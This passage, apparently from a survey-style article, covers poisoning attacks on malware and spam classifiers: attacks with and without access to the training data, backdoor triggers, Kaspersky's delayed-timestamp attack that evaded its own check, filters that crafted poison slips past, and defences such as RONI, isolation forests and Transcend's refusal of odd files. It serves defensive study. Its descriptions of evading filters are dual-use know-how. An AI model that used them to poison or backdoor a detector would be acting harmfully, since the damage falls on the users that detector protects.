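For classification, Deng and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees the training data can raise the error rate in proportion to ε, the share of poison, while one who doesn't can raise it only in proportion to ε². If both constants of proportionality were 1, then 1% poison would add 1 percentage point of error in the first case and 0.01 in the second. But the attacker without the data in this proof doesn't know even roughly where the boundary between the classes lies, whereas anyone can learn roughly what separates malware from benign files by collecting some of each. The proof also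 uses poison with wrong labels.

The LASSO proof assumes a cap on the size of every added example, because otherwise a single example could have an unlimited effect on the model. Deng and colleagues point out that a developer could enforce this cap by clipping. Their result therefore supports using secrecy alongside clipping, but gives no reason to think that secrecy alone would stop extreme files.

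### Replacing the hidden data

Attackers who can't see the training data usually train a surrogate model on their own data to predict how the victim's model will behave. They collect files from sources similar to the vendor's, label them using antivirus verdicts and train a similar classifier. They can then add candidate poison to their training set, retrain the surrogate and check the effect. The results carry over to the victim's model if the two models have learned similar rules, which can happen even if they share no training files.

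How well this works depends on what else the attacker knows. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which of the model's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the training algorithm and its settings.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
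- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Keeping the training data private restricts only the attacker's knowledge of the training instances. To compare the four kinds of restriction, Suciu and colleagues built an attack called StingRay and tested it on a reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM and 545,333 yes-or-no features.

StingRay tries to get one particular malicious app past the detector. It picks benign apps that already resemble the malicious one and adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each, such as the permissions it requests. The altered apps are still harmless, so they should keep their benign labels. If the detector trains on enough of them, it starts to treat the shared features as signs of a benign app. To check the labels, Suciu and colleagues built such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 altered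 apps whose originals still counted as benign, 89% were also judged benign.

These apps are nearly the opposite of black swan files, because StingRay makes each one look ordinary. The results still show how hiding the data affects an attacker who can't choose the labels.

Suciu and colleagues ran the attack on 1,717 malicious apps, using at most 425 altered apps (0.5% of the training set) for each. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate and the percentage that also worked on the real detector.

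| What the attacker knew | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| All 85,148 training apps and all features | 50 | 50 |
| 8,514 of the training apps | 69 | 27 |
| None of the training apps, but 8,514 others like them | 53 | 21 |
| 60% of the features | 77 | 12 |
| 20% of the features | 79 | 3 |

Hiding 90% of the training apps roughly halved the success rate, from 50% to 27%. Hiding the remaining 10% as well reduced it only to 21%, because the attacker had the same number of similar apps. Part of the protection may therefore come from the attacker having few apps, and a determined attacker could collect more. Suciu and colleagues also suggest that the benign apps StingRay alters may have little effect if the victim's training set doesn't contain apps like the originals.

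Attackers with incomplete knowledge also overestimated their chances. When they had a tenth of the training apps, the surrogate predicted success in 69% of cases, more than twice the real figure. An attacker who can't check the result on the victim's model may submit hundreds of apps without success.

Hiding features protected the detector much better than hiding data did. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded in 12% of cases, and one who knew 20% succeeded in 3%. Hiding the algorithm or its settings mattered less, and the success rate stayed at 33% to 35%.

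Hiding training data also reduced the success of attackers who could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. They succeeded in 32% of cases when they had all the training apps, 16% when they had 8,514 of them, and 12% when they had 851.

A second test, on a neural network that classifies photographs, gave different results. The attack worked in 70% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge and in 68% when the attacker had only 70% of the training images. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping training examples secret gives limited resilience, but hiding 30% of the images is a weak test of that. Hiding features didn't help much in this case. The attack worked in 71% of cases when the attacker couldn't see the outer 66% of each image, presumably because the visible part contains much of the same information. Whether hidden features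 would protect a Windows malware classifier may depend on how much they overlap with features the attacker can guess.

Features can also be harder to keep secret than data. A vendor that installs a model on customers' computers has to install the feature extractor too. Chistyakov and Andreev warn that an attacker with full access to a local model can study it for as long as necessary and work out which features it uses. They recommend keeping models on the vendor's servers, although an app on the customer's device may still collect the features. The internal mechanism behind Kaspersky's behavioural logs seems to hide features as well as data. If so, it may protect those models better than keeping the samples secret does.

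### Attackers who know a fifth of the data

Severi and colleagues began their backdoor experiments with an attacker who knew everything about the model and its training data, then took away parts of this knowledge.

Hiding most of the training data from the attacker made little difference. The attack used a 16-feature popular-value trigger, computed on only 20% of EMBER's training files, against boosted trees trained on all of them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the result differed by about 4 percentage points from the same attack with a trigger computed on all the files.

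The attack also worked when the surrogate was the wrong type of model. A blending trigger computed on the neural network reduced the boosted trees' detection of marked malware by about 82 percentage points. With only the 17 features that an attacker can change in working programs, an attack using the wrong type of surrogate still reduced the boosted trees' detection to 55%. That is close to the 56% that a fully informed attacker achieved with the popular-value trigger and the same 17 features.

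Finally, they combined all three limits. The attacker had 20% of the data, could change 17 features, and used a neural network as a surrogate for the boosted trees under attack. With the stealthier blending trigger, detection of marked malware fell by about 10.8% at a poisoning rate of 1% and by about 40% at a rate of 4% (24,000 files).

The attack became this weak mostly for reasons other than secrecy. Even a fully informed attacker with the blending trigger and the same 17 features reduced detection by only 17% at a 1% poisoning rate. Having less data and the wrong surrogate lowered the reduction to 10.8%, a much smaller change than the limit of 17 features caused.

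Severi and colleagues' attacker still had advantages that a real outsider might lack. The 20% came from the victim's own dataset, so it resembled the rest more closely than files from another source would. It also amounted to 120,000 files, about 14 times the 8,514 apps in Suciu and colleagues' test. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that all their attacks require knowing the feature space, but say this assumption is partly justified because the structure of executable files suggests natural features to use.

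The attacks also depend on the data in different ways. StingRay has to move the boundary near one particular app, so the training apps around it matter a great deal. A backdoor creates its own pattern, so the attacker mainly needs to know which features the model relies on in general, and a modest sample can show that. An attack that uses black swan files to exploit a thinly covered group of programs would probably depend on local details, as StingRay does, so secrecy would hinder it, but secrecy would hardly hinder an attack that relies on how extreme the files are.

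### Private data that outsiders can add to

Keeping a training set private doesn't necessarily stop outsiders from adding files to it. Outsiders can read a frozen public dataset but can't add to it after its release, while a feed such as VirusTotal can let them do both. If a company collects data from its customers' computers, outsiders can't read the collection, but they may be able to add to it by getting files onto those computers.

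Kaspersky tested a case of this kind on its own spam filter. Its Securelist article *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second scan. The model uses technical headers, such as the message ID and the name of the sending program. When the spam filter scans a message for a customer who has agreed to share data, it sends the headers and its verdict to Kaspersky, which uses them to train the model. Outsiders can't see this training data, but they can add to it by emailing those customers.

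The imagined attacker wants a rival company's mail quarantined. They send Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The filter correctly labels these messages as spam, and the model learns to associate the headers with spam. According to Securelist, an attacker needs to know which features the model uses and how Kaspersky generates the training data. Securelist does not list the training examples themselves among the things an attacker needs to know.

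The researchers simulated this by adding such headers, with the verdict "spam", to samples of the training and test data. Once poisoned samples made up more than 5% of the data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real mail. Its precision and recall, two standard measures of a filter's accuracy, hardly changed. But with 100 million training emails, 5% is 5 million messages, and according to Securelist, monitoring systems would probably detect so many.

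A backdoor required much less poison. Some mail programs put a timestamp in the message identifier, so the researchers gave the poisoned messages a timestamp matching the day of the model's release. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, which would be 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was then enough to shift the model's verdict on the rival's mail. They also tried a timestamp a year after the release, since an attacker is unlikely to know the release date. Tests before release showed no sign of that attack.

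Kaspersky then developed a statistical check that compares how the old and new models score legitimate mail. It detected significant changes after the other attacks, but not after the delayed one. Kaspersky also recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or addresses, though an attacker could get around this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

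The poison in this test imitated ordinary mail, so the test is little evidence about strange examples, but it weakens the idea that privacy alone keeps training data safe. Chistyakov and Andreev write that Kaspersky collects its malware training data itself, but they don't say how much of it comes from places where outsiders can leave files. To stop outsiders from adding files to its training data, a company has to choose or vet what it includes. On Kaspersky's website, Nikita Benkovich, its head of technology research, advises developers to know where their training samples come from and suggests that a hand-picked dataset might be harder to tamper with than an open one. But vetting by hand is practical only for small collections.

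### What a finished model reveals about its data

A model may leak information about its training data even if nobody can download the dataset. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a file tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can work without access to the model's internals. The researchers trained a second model to recognise how the first one's predictions differ between examples it was trained on and other examples. A model is often more confident about its training examples, especially if it has memorised details instead of learning general patterns.

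Such attacks can identify unusual examples more easily than ordinary ones. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), research has found that the training samples models memorise and leak are often outliers. In the six-file example, a decision tree classifies the benign file at 100 correctly only if it trained on that file, so anyone who holds the file can tell from one verdict whether the developer probably trained on it. For a file at 2, the verdict is the same whether or not the tree trained on it.

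An attacker could submit black swan files, then test them on the next version of the product to see which ones the vendor had probably trained on. The test isn't conclusive, since similar files or a new allowlist entry can also change a verdict.

Finding out what else is in the training set is harder. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that these attacks are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. One reason is that most candidates were never in the training set, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong answers. If *p* is the share of candidates that really were in the training set, the precision of the attack, meaning the share of its positive answers that are right, is

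*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of members it identifies and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly names. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 files, of which a vendor trained on 10%, and the attack has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. It correctly names 500 files and wrongly names 90, for a precision of 85%. If the vendor trained on only 1% of them, it correctly names 50 and wrongly names 99, and the precision drops to 34%.

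Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% because they ask whether an attack can expose a particular person. A poisoner could manage with less, since a rough picture of the training set may be enough. But membership inference works only on files the attacker already has. An attacker with 100,000 suitable files can train a surrogate on them directly, and would gain little from learning that 500 of them are also in the vendor's collection. The review covers datasets of hospital records and photographs, among others, but no malware, so malware classifiers could leak more or less than the models it covers.

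*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) notes that membership inference is more feasible with full access to an open-source model than with a model behind an online interface. Chistyakov and Andreev recommend cloud models for the same reason, along with anonymising the training data. Developers of malware detectors don't always treat membership inference as their problem to solve. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) proposes a privacy-conscious way to detect Android malware and lists membership inference among the risks, but its design doesn't address it.

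### Is this security by obscurity?

Security engineers distrust "security by obscurity", in which a defence depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. Such a defence fails once the secret is out, and relying on it may have led its designers to neglect stronger ones. A training set could leak through an employee, a break-in or the feeds that a vendor exports to its partners.

Deng and colleagues reply that their case is different because the attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution of the data, and the only secret is which examples the developer happened to draw. They compare this to the secret randomness that cryptography relies on. They also distinguish secrecy from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much. Unlike secrecy, differential privacy protects against poisoning even if the attacker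 can see the entire training set.

The comparison with cryptography only partly applies to malware. A cryptographic key is random, so collecting other people's keys doesn't help anyone guess it, and it is easy to replace. A malware training set overlaps with files that anyone can find on public services, and a vendor can't replace millions of labelled files after a leak. The vendor could train each version of the classifier on a new random selection from a larger pool, which would keep the exact selection secret even if the pool leaked. But two large random selections from the same pool have nearly the same patterns, so this would mainly hinder attacks that depend on a few particular files.

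A better argument for secrecy is that an attacker may need more attempts or more poisoned files, which gives the vendor more chances to notice. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds half of the time, as StingRay did with full knowledge, needs two attempts on average. One who succeeds 21% of the time needs nearly five. Severi and colleagues' weakest attacker got a much larger effect by supplying four times as much poison. A vendor that doesn't look for unusual submissions benefits much less from secrecy.

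### The price of secrecy

Keeping training data private also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in it. Suciu and colleagues submitted 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal. Of these, 7,785 were made from apps that were labelled benign in the Drebin dataset but that VirusTotal now flagged as malicious. They think antivirus products had probably begun to detect these apps after Drebin's makers labelled them. They were able to discover this because Drebin is available to researchers. Only the vendor can check a private dataset for outdated labels.

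Shared data also let researchers compare methods on the same files. CrowdStrike, a security company whose staff worked on EMBER2024 with Joyce and colleagues, says that more than 700 academic papers have cited the original EMBER paper. Researchers have used the dataset to measure how quickly classifiers become outdated, study attacks and defences, and teach students. CrowdStrike also credits the dataset with helping to improve detection in commercial products, including its own. It lists customers' privacy and the need to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers among the obstacles to publishing such data.

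Much of what is known about poisoning malware classifiers comes from open datasets. Severi and colleagues could measure their attacks on EMBER because they had its file features, labels and published baseline model. If every vendor had kept its data private, attackers would have found it harder to build surrogate models, but independent researchers would have had little evidence about which attacks work.

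A vendor can support such research without publishing the data behind its product. It can contribute to a separate benchmark, as CrowdStrike did, or publish feature vectors without the files. These releases can still help attackers. EMBER2024 includes the code used to collect and label its files, so anyone with sufficient access to VirusTotal can build a similar dataset for later months. Such a dataset is useful for studying concept drift, but it is also most of what an attacker would need to train a surrogate.

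Vendors can also test their private systems themselves and publish the results, as Kaspersky did with DeepQuarantine. Kaspersky disclosed a weakness without releasing any customer's mail, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment or try an attack that its researchers didn't think of. Chistyakov and Andreev recommend security audits and simulated attacks during development. A vendor could let independent testers try black swan files on a copy of its training set, without letting them take the data away.

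## Screening strange files out of the training set

A vendor that can't stop outsiders from submitting files can still screen out suspicious ones before training. Screening seems well suited to black swan files, which are conspicuous by definition. But each of the common rules for deciding which files are suspicious relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

### Distance from the class centre

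The simplest filter has three steps. The developer averages the feature vectors of the benign training files to find the benign centre, and does the same for the malicious files. The developer then measures how far each file lies from the centre of its own class, and finally drops the files beyond a chosen limit. If μ_y is the centre of class *y* and *r*_y is the limit for that class, the filter keeps a file with feature vector *x* and label *y* only if

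‖*x* − μ_y‖ ≤ *r*_y.

This rule assumes that each class forms one compact group and that harmful poison lies outside it. The first assumption fits benign software poorly, because printer drivers, games and custom tools may form many separate groups, some far from the average.

In the six-file example, the benign centre is 2 and the malicious centre is 6. With a limit of 2 for both classes, the filter keeps benign files from 0 to 4 and malicious files from 4 to 8. It drops a file at 100 whatever its label.

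Those centres came from clean data. If the developer computes them after the odd files have been added, those files shift the centre towards themselves. One malicious file at 100 moves the malicious centre from 6 to 29.5, but it is still the farthest file from that centre. With three such files, the centre is 53, and the ordinary malicious file at 5 is slightly farther away than the odd ones, so a filter that drops the farthest file would drop the ordinary one. Using the median as the centre avoids this as long as the odd files make up less than half of the class.

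Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined this rule with a second one, the slab, which considers only the direction from one class centre to the other. It keeps a file if

|⟨*x* − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ *s*_y,

where μ_−y is the centre of the other class and *s*_y is another limit. With thousands of features, a file's total distance may be normal even though it lies far out in the one direction that separates malware from benign files. The slab catches such files, but ignores oddities in every other direction.

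### How a filter limits the damage

Suppose an attacker adds one file to the six, and it passes the filter with the limit of 2. The old hinge-loss line, *x* − 4, has no loss on the six ordinary files. The worst file that can pass is at 4, where the line has a loss of 1, so the line's total loss on all seven files is at most 1. The retrained model minimises that total, so its own total can't be higher. Every misclassified file adds at least 1 to the total, so the retrained model can get at most one file wrong. Without the filter, a benign file at 100 gives the old line a loss of 97, and the same reasoning only limits the retrained model to 97 errors, which is no help when there are seven files.

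Steinhardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general bound. If the attacker adds ε poisoned files for every clean one, the average loss after the attack is at most about

min over θ of [average loss on the clean files + ε × the largest loss on any file that passes].

The attacker may choose any label and any position that the filter allows, so the bound also covers correctly labelled files.

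Steinhardt and colleagues tested the combined filter with linear SVMs on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. The filter used the true class centres, which a real developer wouldn't know exactly. Even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and they certified that it would stay below 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. A classifier for IMDB film reviews was much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison that passed the filter raised its error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the nearly 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which give an attacker more room inside the filter's limits.

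The guarantee weakened when the filter computed the centres from poisoned data. The image tasks remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attack shifted the centres enough to change the direction along which the slab measures, and the error reached 40% for the digits and 22% for the animals. A malware vendor could reduce this risk by computing the centres from files its staff have vetted.

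The bound also assumes that the model does about as well on new files as on its training files, and that removing outliers from the unpoisoned data doesn't change the model much. The second assumption is doubtful for malware, because some of those outliers belong to new families that the model needs to learn. The method also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, so these percentages can't be applied to commercial malware classifiers.

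### Attacks that pass common filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters against attackers who plan for them.

| Filter | Drops a file if | Assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Centre distance | it lies far from its class centre | each class forms one group |
| Slab | it lies far from its class centre along the line between the two centres | only that direction matters |
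| Loss | a model trained on all the data, including poison, fits it badly | the model will not fit the poison |
| Subspace | the main directions of variation in the data describe it badly | clean files vary in only a few directions |
| Nearest neighbours | its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | poisoned files are isolated |

The loss filter can fail badly in the seven-file example. When the outlier is a benign file at 100, the hinge-loss model classifies every file as benign. The outlier then has zero loss and the three ordinary malicious files have high loss, so the filter would drop the malicious files and keep the outlier.

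Koh and colleagues set each filter to remove 5% of each class and let the attacker add 3% poisoned data. Their best attacks raised an SVM's error from 3% to 24% on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, whichever of the five filters the developer used. The filters stopped all the older attacks tested, which were not designed to evade filters.

The new attacks placed poisoned examples close together, so that they looked normal to the nearest-neighbour filter and usually to the subspace and loss filters. To pass the other two filters, the attacks searched for harmful positions only within those filters' limits. Grouping the examples barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for an SVM or logistic regression and a suitable fixed filter, copies of just two distinct examples, one in each class, can have the same effect as any more varied set. Removing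 exact duplicates does little to help, because the attacker can add small random differences to the copies.

These attackers had the large advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They also chose the labels, so Koh and colleagues say their attacks are not clean-label. The attack that gradually adjusted the poison had no appreciable effect on the handwritten digits. The loss filter was much more effective when the attacker was wrong about the defender's loss function or training algorithm, which gives a vendor some reason to keep those details private.

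The centre-distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker could place examples far enough out to change the model arbitrarily. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added almost nothing. A simple distance limit therefore stops the most extreme black swan files, and the poison that got through was less conspicuous.

Some filters measure a file's influence on the model instead of its position. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods from robust statistics that estimate the average gradient while limiting the influence of outliers. Roughly, these methods are guaranteed to identify a single example as an outlier if it has a large effect on the model. In the six-file example, the malicious file at 100 has no gradient at the old hinge-loss line, so there would be no reason to remove it. The benign file at 100 has a gradient about 100 units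 long and would stand out. This approach is closer to what a vendor needs because it separates strange files that would change the model from those that wouldn't.

### Testing each file's effect

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures harm more directly. The developer trains one model on a sample of the data and another on the same sample plus the file being screened. Both models classify a separate set of test files with known labels. If the second model does worse by more than a threshold, the developer drops the file. The developer can set this threshold by measuring the average effect of ordinary training examples. In the earlier notation, RONI estimates *R*(*D* ∪ *B*) − *R*(*D*) for a batch *B* that contains one file.

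In tests by Huang and colleagues, RONI rejected every message in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Even one such message has a large effect if the training sample is small.

StingRay, the attack that makes benign Android apps resemble one malicious app, got past RONI, which relies on each harmful example doing measurable harm by itself. StingRay can use hundreds of apps against a single target, so any one of them may change no verdict. Suciu and colleagues also built a test like RONI's into the attack to discard any altered app that noticeably harms the attacker's own model.

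Suciu and colleagues then adapted RONI to targeted attacks. Their version measures a training example's effect on the classification of one known misclassified file, instead of on general accuracy. This helps only after somebody has discovered the mistake, and it can still miss examples that work only in combination. Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay evaded this version too.

The attack also got past a third defence, micromodels, in which the developer trains a separate classifier on the data from each period. The classifiers vote on every training example, and the developer removes those voted suspicious. This assumes that an attack affects only a few periods and that the timestamps are reliable. Someone who submits a few files every week for a year would break the first assumption.

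RONI would probably catch a lone black swan file that reverses a least-squares model or compresses a feature's scale. A thousand strange files that each do a little harm could pass unless the developer groups similar files and tests them together. The test files also have to include the kinds of programs that the model would start to misclassify. A developer who tests without harmless Go programs, for example, won't notice that the model has begun to flag Go programs in general.

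The number of models is another obstacle. Checking all of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files would take about 600,000 training runs. If each run took one minute, the full check would take about 14 months on one machine. A vendor could test only the files that another filter has marked as strange.

### Filters on poisoned Windows files

Severi and colleagues tested three other filters on the backdoor attacks described earlier, so their results allow a direct comparison between strange and inconspicuous poison. They used the versions of the attacks limited to 17 features, with 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set). Before filtering, they reduced each feature vector to the 32 features that mattered most to the model, assuming that an attacker would target those.

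The first filter uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups of files. Files that share a trigger should form an unusually tight group. The filter scores how well each file fits its group and removes the file with a probability that depends on that score.

The second filter, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the benign files vary most, scores each file by how far it lies along that direction, and removes the 15% with the highest scores. It relies on the poison differing enough from the clean files to stand out along that direction.

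The third filter, an isolation forest, splits the data at random values of random features until each file is alone. Strange files should need fewer splits. In the seven-file example, a random threshold between 1 and 100 has a 94% chance of separating the file at 100 from the others on the first split. The method assumes that poison files are rare and unlike the rest of the data.

The table compares the rare-value trigger with the blending trigger, which uses a combination that many natural benign files share. Each cell gives the number of poisoned files removed (out of 6,000), then the number of other benign files removed.

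| Model and filter | Rare values: poison / benign | Blending: poison / benign |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, clustering | 3,825 / 102,251 | 1,607 / 115,282 |
| LightGBM, spectral signatures | 962 / 45,000 | 328 / 45,000 |
| LightGBM, isolation forest | 6,000 / 11,184 | 204 / 8,927 |
| EmberNN, clustering | 3,075 / 137,597 | 1,610 / 120,401 |
| EmberNN, spectral signatures | 906 / 45,000 | 904 / 45,000 |
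| EmberNN, isolation forest | 6,000 / 14,512 | 175 / 13,289 |

The isolation forest caught all of the strange poisoned files and almost none of the blended ones. It also caught all 6,000 files with the popular-value trigger, whose values are each common but rarely occur together. After it removed the rare-value files, LightGBM's detection of marked malware rose from 59% to 99%. With the blending trigger, detection stayed at about 83%.

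The other two filters look worse when compared with random removal. Spectral signatures discarded 15% of the benign files. Removing that share of all files at random would remove about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, and the filter removed between 904 and 962 in three of the four cases in the table and 328 in the fourth. Clustering did better than chance against the rare-value trigger on LightGBM, where it removed 64% of the poisoned files and about a third of the benign ones. Against the blending trigger, it removed a smaller share of the poisoned files than of the benign ones.

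Strange poison was therefore easier to catch, but only with the right filter and the right features. When Severi and colleagues ran the isolation forest on EMBER's full feature vectors, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. The trigger changed at most 17 of 2,351 features, and the variation in the others hid it. A file that is odd in hundreds of features might still stand out, but a filter won't necessarily flag a file just because it is strange in the features the model relies on.

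The isolation forest's success also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that groups of poisoned examples can hide one another. Sampling may explain the difference, because isolation forests usually build each tree from a small random sample. A sample of 256 files, a common size, would contain only about five of the 6,000 poisoned ones. A nearest-neighbour filter that searches the whole training set would find thousands of close neighbours for each poisoned file.

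### Three models that have to agree

Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter in a simulated pipeline that adds new files to its training data. They combined Windows programs with feature vectors from EMBER2024, then split the data. The defender trained a LightGBM model on 40%, received 20% as new files, trained the filter on 20%, and kept 20% for testing. The attacker had a different type of model, a random forest trained on public data.

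Dolejš and colleagues made the poison by adding imports, sections from benign programs, or both to malicious programs, without changing what the programs did. In the main test, these files were wrongly labelled "benign" in the training set, so this was not a black swan attack, but the researchers also ran the test with correct labels.

The mildest change, adding two imports, most reduced the model's recall (the share of malware it caught). Recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0% when files altered this way made up 2.85% of the training data. The most heavily altered files made up 6.7% of the training data but reduced recall only to 93.1%. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that the lightly altered files lay closer to the model's decision boundary.

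Part of the lost recall may come from the choice of threshold, though, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79, while the false-alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. A measure of how well the scores rank malicious files above benign ones, regardless of threshold, hardly changed (0.992 in both cases). At an equal false-alarm rate, the loss of recall might have been much smaller.

Dolejš and colleagues report that performance remained stable when the labels were correct, but they don't give the figures. They conclude that the wrong labels caused the damage. This agrees with the results in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, where correctly labelled modified malware made later evasion harder.

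The filter consisted of three LightGBM models: a byte model based on the distribution of byte values, a content model based on text and libraries, and a structural model based on the structure of the file. A file entered the training set only if all three models agreed, and the defender could send the rest to analysts. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added little. The byte model alone stopped 25.0% and the content model 18.4%.

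The 95.6% figure covers only the heavily altered files, not the files with two added imports, which did the most damage. Dolejš and colleagues write that the structural model could readily detect changes to imports as well, but they give no percentage for this. They also used a reduced set of 12,500 programs and tested only one round of poisoning, whereas a real pipeline would face repeated attempts.

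If all three models confidently classify a file as malicious, it passes the filter, however far it is from the training data. This kind of filter is useful against wrong labels but may let black swan files through.

### Useful files that look like poison

New malware families and unusual legitimate programs are also strange, so a filter that drops the strangest files will remove some of them along with the poison. Suppose a vendor has a million training files and always drops the strangest 1%. All the numbers in this table are invented.

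| Group | Files | Dropped | Share of the group dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 996,100 | 8,085 | 0.8% |
| Unusual legitimate programs | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| A new malware family | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Black swan files | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The filter removes 95% of the poison, but 9,525 of the 10,000 files it drops are genuine. It drops 60% of the new family's examples just when the model needs to learn that family. Without an attack, the filter still drops 10,000 files, all of them genuine.

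The vendor may not notice the damage in its overall accuracy figures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that detection of the new family falls from 90% to 60%, and the family makes up 80 of 100,000 malicious test files. The model misses 24 more files, which lowers its overall detection rate by only 0.024 percentage points. Customers who encounter that family would notice the drop much more. A filter that requires five close neighbours could remove every member of a family with five or fewer members, and EMBER2024 has many families that small.

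In Severi and colleagues' tests, the isolation forest removed about 3% to 5% of the benign files, and clustering removed 31% to 46%. Severi and colleagues did not report which kinds of programs were removed, or how often the filtered models raised false alarms. Since the poison was benign, the published counts also do not measure lost malware.

Dolejš and colleagues' filter rejected 15.5% of the clean data. They cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. At the same rejection rate, analysts would get about 87,000 files a day from those samples alone, far too many to examine by hand. Dolejš and colleagues don't break down the rejected files by family either, so neither study measures how much of a new family a filter would remove.

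Screening can also discard files that would make the model stronger. For instance, a filter that looks for signs of tampering would probably remove correctly labelled modified malware, even though training on it makes later evasion harder.

A vendor could set aside, rather than delete, the strangest files that a filter flags until similar files arrive from unrelated customers. A spreading malware family would eventually produce such files, and the vendor could use signatures to detect it in the meantime. However, the delay would leave the classifier outdated for longer, and an attacker with many accounts could make one batch of files appear to come from unrelated sources.

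## Refusing to judge strange files

After screening its training set, a vendor can also have the product refuse to classify strange files once it is in use, which Chistyakov and Andreev recommend alongside keeping training data private. They write that Kaspersky has developed a method to estimate the "level of trust" for a prediction, which lets its behavioural models recognise and refuse such files.

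Chistyakov and Andreev don't explain how the method works, and a brief search found no paper or patent that does, though one may exist. They mention the method only for behavioural models, which use a neural network to separate clean logs from malicious ones, according to Kaspersky's *machine learning in cybersecurity*. They don't say whether Kaspersky's models for files that haven't run yet can also refuse to judge a file. The evidence on refusal therefore comes from methods that other researchers have published.

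A level of trust has to measure more than the model's confidence. In the six-file example, the hinge-loss line's confidence is far higher for a new file at 100 than for any ordinary file, even though the nearest training file is 93 units away. A rule that refuses only uncertain verdicts would refuse a file at 4.1 and accept the one at 100.

### Refusal leaves the model as it is

Chistyakov and Andreev write that refusing to classify strange files stops those files from breaking the model. This is true only if the vendor also keeps them out of the training set, because refusing to classify a file affects only what happens to that file and doesn't change the model's parameters.

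Suppose a benign file at 100 has flattened the hinge-loss line, so that the model passes every file. The malicious files at 5, 6 and 7 are ordinary, so a rule that refuses strange files would not catch them, and the model would pass them. The vendor could have prevented this only by rejecting the file at 100 before training.

Refusal is more useful when the damage is confined to a nearly empty region, as with the decision tree that classified everything above 53.5 as benign. A malicious file at 60 is 53 units from the nearest ordinary training file, so a refusal rule based on the six ordinary files would stop it. The vendor should base the rule on files it has vetted, because a rule based on the poisoned training set would accept files near the poison.

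### Ranking a new file against earlier ones

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a refusal method for malware classifiers that ranks each new file against earlier ones. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method works and introduces faster versions, called Transcendent.

The model first classifies the new file as usual. The method then scores how strange the file is compared with earlier files of the class the model chose, and does the same for a set of calibration files from that class. If *k* of the *n* calibration files are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is

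*p* = *k*/*n*.

The method refuses the verdict if *p* is below a threshold for that class. Conformal prediction, the statistical theory behind the method, often uses a version that also counts the new file:

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

If there are 99 calibration files and a new file is stranger than all of them, its p-value is 0 under the first formula and 0.01 under the second. Both are below a threshold of 0.05, so the file is refused. If seven calibration files are at least as strange as the new file, its p-value is about 0.07 under the first formula and 0.08 under the second, so the classifier's verdict is kept.

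With the second formula, the threshold also sets the maximum share of files refused, assuming they come from the same source as the calibration files. Each new file is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so a threshold of 0.05 refuses at most 5% of them. Concept drift and attacks both break that assumption. Barbero and colleagues treat a very low p-value as a sign that the assumption has failed and that the model's verdict is unreliable.

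In practice, Transcendent tunes its thresholds instead of fixing them at 0.05. The developer has the model classify calibration files, which were held back from training, then searches for the thresholds that best separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. Barbero and colleagues let the model refuse at most 15% of these files, because without a limit it could score almost perfectly by judging only the easiest ones.

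The original method also had to train a new model for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Setting aside a single calibration set cut this to 11.5 hours. Another version splits the training data into ten parts and trains ten models, each calibrated on a different part. It accepts a verdict only if most of the ten accept it. This took about 36 hours of processor time, but the ten models can run in parallel.

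### Strange in which sense?

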